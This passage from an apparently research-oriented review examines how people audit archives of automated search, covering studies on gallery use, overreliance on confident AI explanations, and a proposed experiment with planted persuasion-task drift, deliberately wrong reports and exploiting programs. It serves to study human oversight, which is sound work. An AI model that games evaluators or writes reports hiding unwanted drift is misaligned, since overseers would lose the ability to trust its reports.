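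The next table shows where users in the field study spent their time and where they found the designs they passed on. It covers only people who used both the editor and at least one gallery.

| Part of the tool | Share of designs passed on | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Random gallery | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Body shape gallery | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Wheel size gallery | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Wheel speed gallery | 23.2% | 6.3% |
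| Editor | 32.2% | 59.5% |

People chose more designs from each MAP-Elites gallery than from the random one, but they did not spend significantly more time in the MAP-Elites galleries. The galleries differed in how many distinct designs they showed during a session, which could explain part of the difference in the number chosen.

In the laboratory, the students saw one MAP-Elites gallery and one random gallery without knowing which was which. Every student who took designs from the galleries took more from the MAP-Elites one. Afterwards, four students said they preferred the MAP-Elites gallery overall, five preferred the random one and three were divided. Three of the five who preferred the random gallery had taken more designs from the MAP-Elites one. People's opinions of a tool can therefore differ from how they use it, which is another reason to be careful with EvoMaestro's ratings.

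The researchers have drawn two different conclusions from these data. *From Metrics to Meaning* credits the MAP-Elites galleries with greater engagement and better designs. The earlier *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024) found no convincing evidence that MAP-Elites suggestions helped the design process more than random ones. The earlier conclusion fits the data better, because the gains in engagement and quality come from comparing people who opened any gallery with people who opened none.

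This was a design task, not an audit, so nobody had to say what the archive contained or what was missing from it. Users also never learned exactly which features the galleries measured, and one student complained of "limited information on what I was actually looking at". The studies therefore can't show whether a well-labelled grid map helps people understand an archive, but they suggest that visible scores guide attention. Four of the 12 students said the galleries took little effort to use because they simply picked the designs with the best scores, and an auditor in a hurry might do the same.

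### Whether explanations help people spot errors

Another risk of written reports is that readers may take fluency as a sign of accuracy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models present invented content in the same confident style as facts. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of machine-written answers, one of which was objectively better, and did not always trust the better one more.

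*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people notice wrong answers. The participants were high-school graduates, who saw difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry together with an AI model's answers. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, much like an auditor reading about a program outside their field. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

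| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns because half of the answers were wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by five percentage points and of right answers by 14, so people's judgements improved slightly overall. The group with no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted.

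Showing people arguments for and against an answer had the most encouraging result, because they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 47% and 58% could be chance. Still, an auditor could easily try this by asking a second model to argue against each main claim in a report, using entries from the archive.

Experts can reject correct suggestions from AI more often than they accept wrong ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI partners. For some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams failed to switch to a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. Overall, people and AI together did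 better than either alone.

The players were most easily misled when one of the AI systems repeated their team's wrong answer. In those cases, teams missed the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Similarly, an auditor who expects a search to be going well, and reads the same in a report, might dismiss a chart that shows otherwise. The players were also influenced by features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right. Their error rate fell from 28% to 18% with practice, but they soon learned from the game whether they had been right, and auditors seldom get such feedback.

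Links from a report to the archive entries may help less than hoped. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites another in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. The effect may depend largely on whether people open the links, which software could easily record.

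Readers may also judge a report by its small mistakes. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), people who reviewed generated explanations of software tests quickly lost confidence when they found even minor errors. One participant said that simple clarifications could build confidence when the topic was unfamiliar. A report with no obvious mistakes could therefore win an auditor's trust even if its main claim were wrong.

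### A study that would test auditors

None of these studies compared people's account of an archive with what it contained. The easiest way to start would be to use the answers EvoMaestro's 12 participants have already given. Someone could run all the programs on a stricter evaluator to find the exploits, then count how many each participant had found and how many legitimate programs each had mistaken for exploits.

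A full study, along the lines of the test outlined in the previous sections, would need an archive with known contents. Suppose two people sort all 400 tasks in an archive like the imaginary one into agreed categories. The researchers then make three versions, each divided into four dated quarters:

- In the unchanged version, persuasion tasks make up 1% of every quarter.
- In the drifting version, their share rises from 1% to 2%, 7% and finally 30%.
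- In the harmless version, coding tasks gradually replace arithmetic tasks, which the overseers have said they don't mind.

The harmless version is included to identify readers who flag any change as harmful. The persuasion tasks should match the tasks they replace in length and difficulty, and should come from a real search with a different goal, because people may spot artificial tasks too easily.

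Each participant would work on one version for an hour. One group would read random entries, as in a spot check. Another would use maps and a family tree, a third would get a written report, and a fourth would get the same report with links to the entries. Some of the reports should be wrong, such as by describing the drifting search as stable. *Show me the evidence* (2026) uses a similar design for fact-checking. Its participants saw correct and incorrect AI verdicts, with different explanations or none, and chose whether to accept each verdict or do more research.

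The researchers could also borrow the two-step method that Gor and colleagues used. Some participants would spend ten minutes with the entries and write down their answers before seeing the report, then answer again after reading it. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether the report had corrected their mistakes or introduced new ones.

The answers need scores that someone can calculate without judging how well they are written.

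| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| What share of the latest quarter does each category have? | Half the sum of the errors, in percentage points |
| Has the search changed in a way its overseers would not want? | Rate of correct alarms minus rate of false alarms |
| Which entries should the overseers read? | Precision and recall against the list of planted tasks |
| How sure are you that your answer about the change is right? | Average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 if right and 0 if wrong |

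Suppose the last quarter has 45% arithmetic, 25% coding and 30% persuasion, but a reader believes the shares are still 65%, 34% and 1%. The errors are 20, 9 and 29 percentage points, so the score is 29, where 0 is perfect.

False alarms lower the detection score as much as missed changes do. A group that flags 80% of the drifting archives and 60% of the others scores 0.2, while a group that flags 60% and 10% scores 0.5, although it missed more of the drift. The confidence score, where lower is better, penalises misplaced certainty. A reader who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

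Participants should also fill in EvoMaestro's questionnaire. If people who rate a tool as easy to understand also answer more accurately, later studies could use ratings as a simpler substitute for a full test.

Such a study would have to be much larger than those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

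people who see the drifting version, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that notice the drift. If a report raised that share from 40% to 60%, n would be about 95. If it raised the share from 30% to 70%, 21 would be enough. Participants could judge several archives each, which would reduce the number of people needed. But answers from the same person tend to be alike, so four archives per person would not replace four times as many people.
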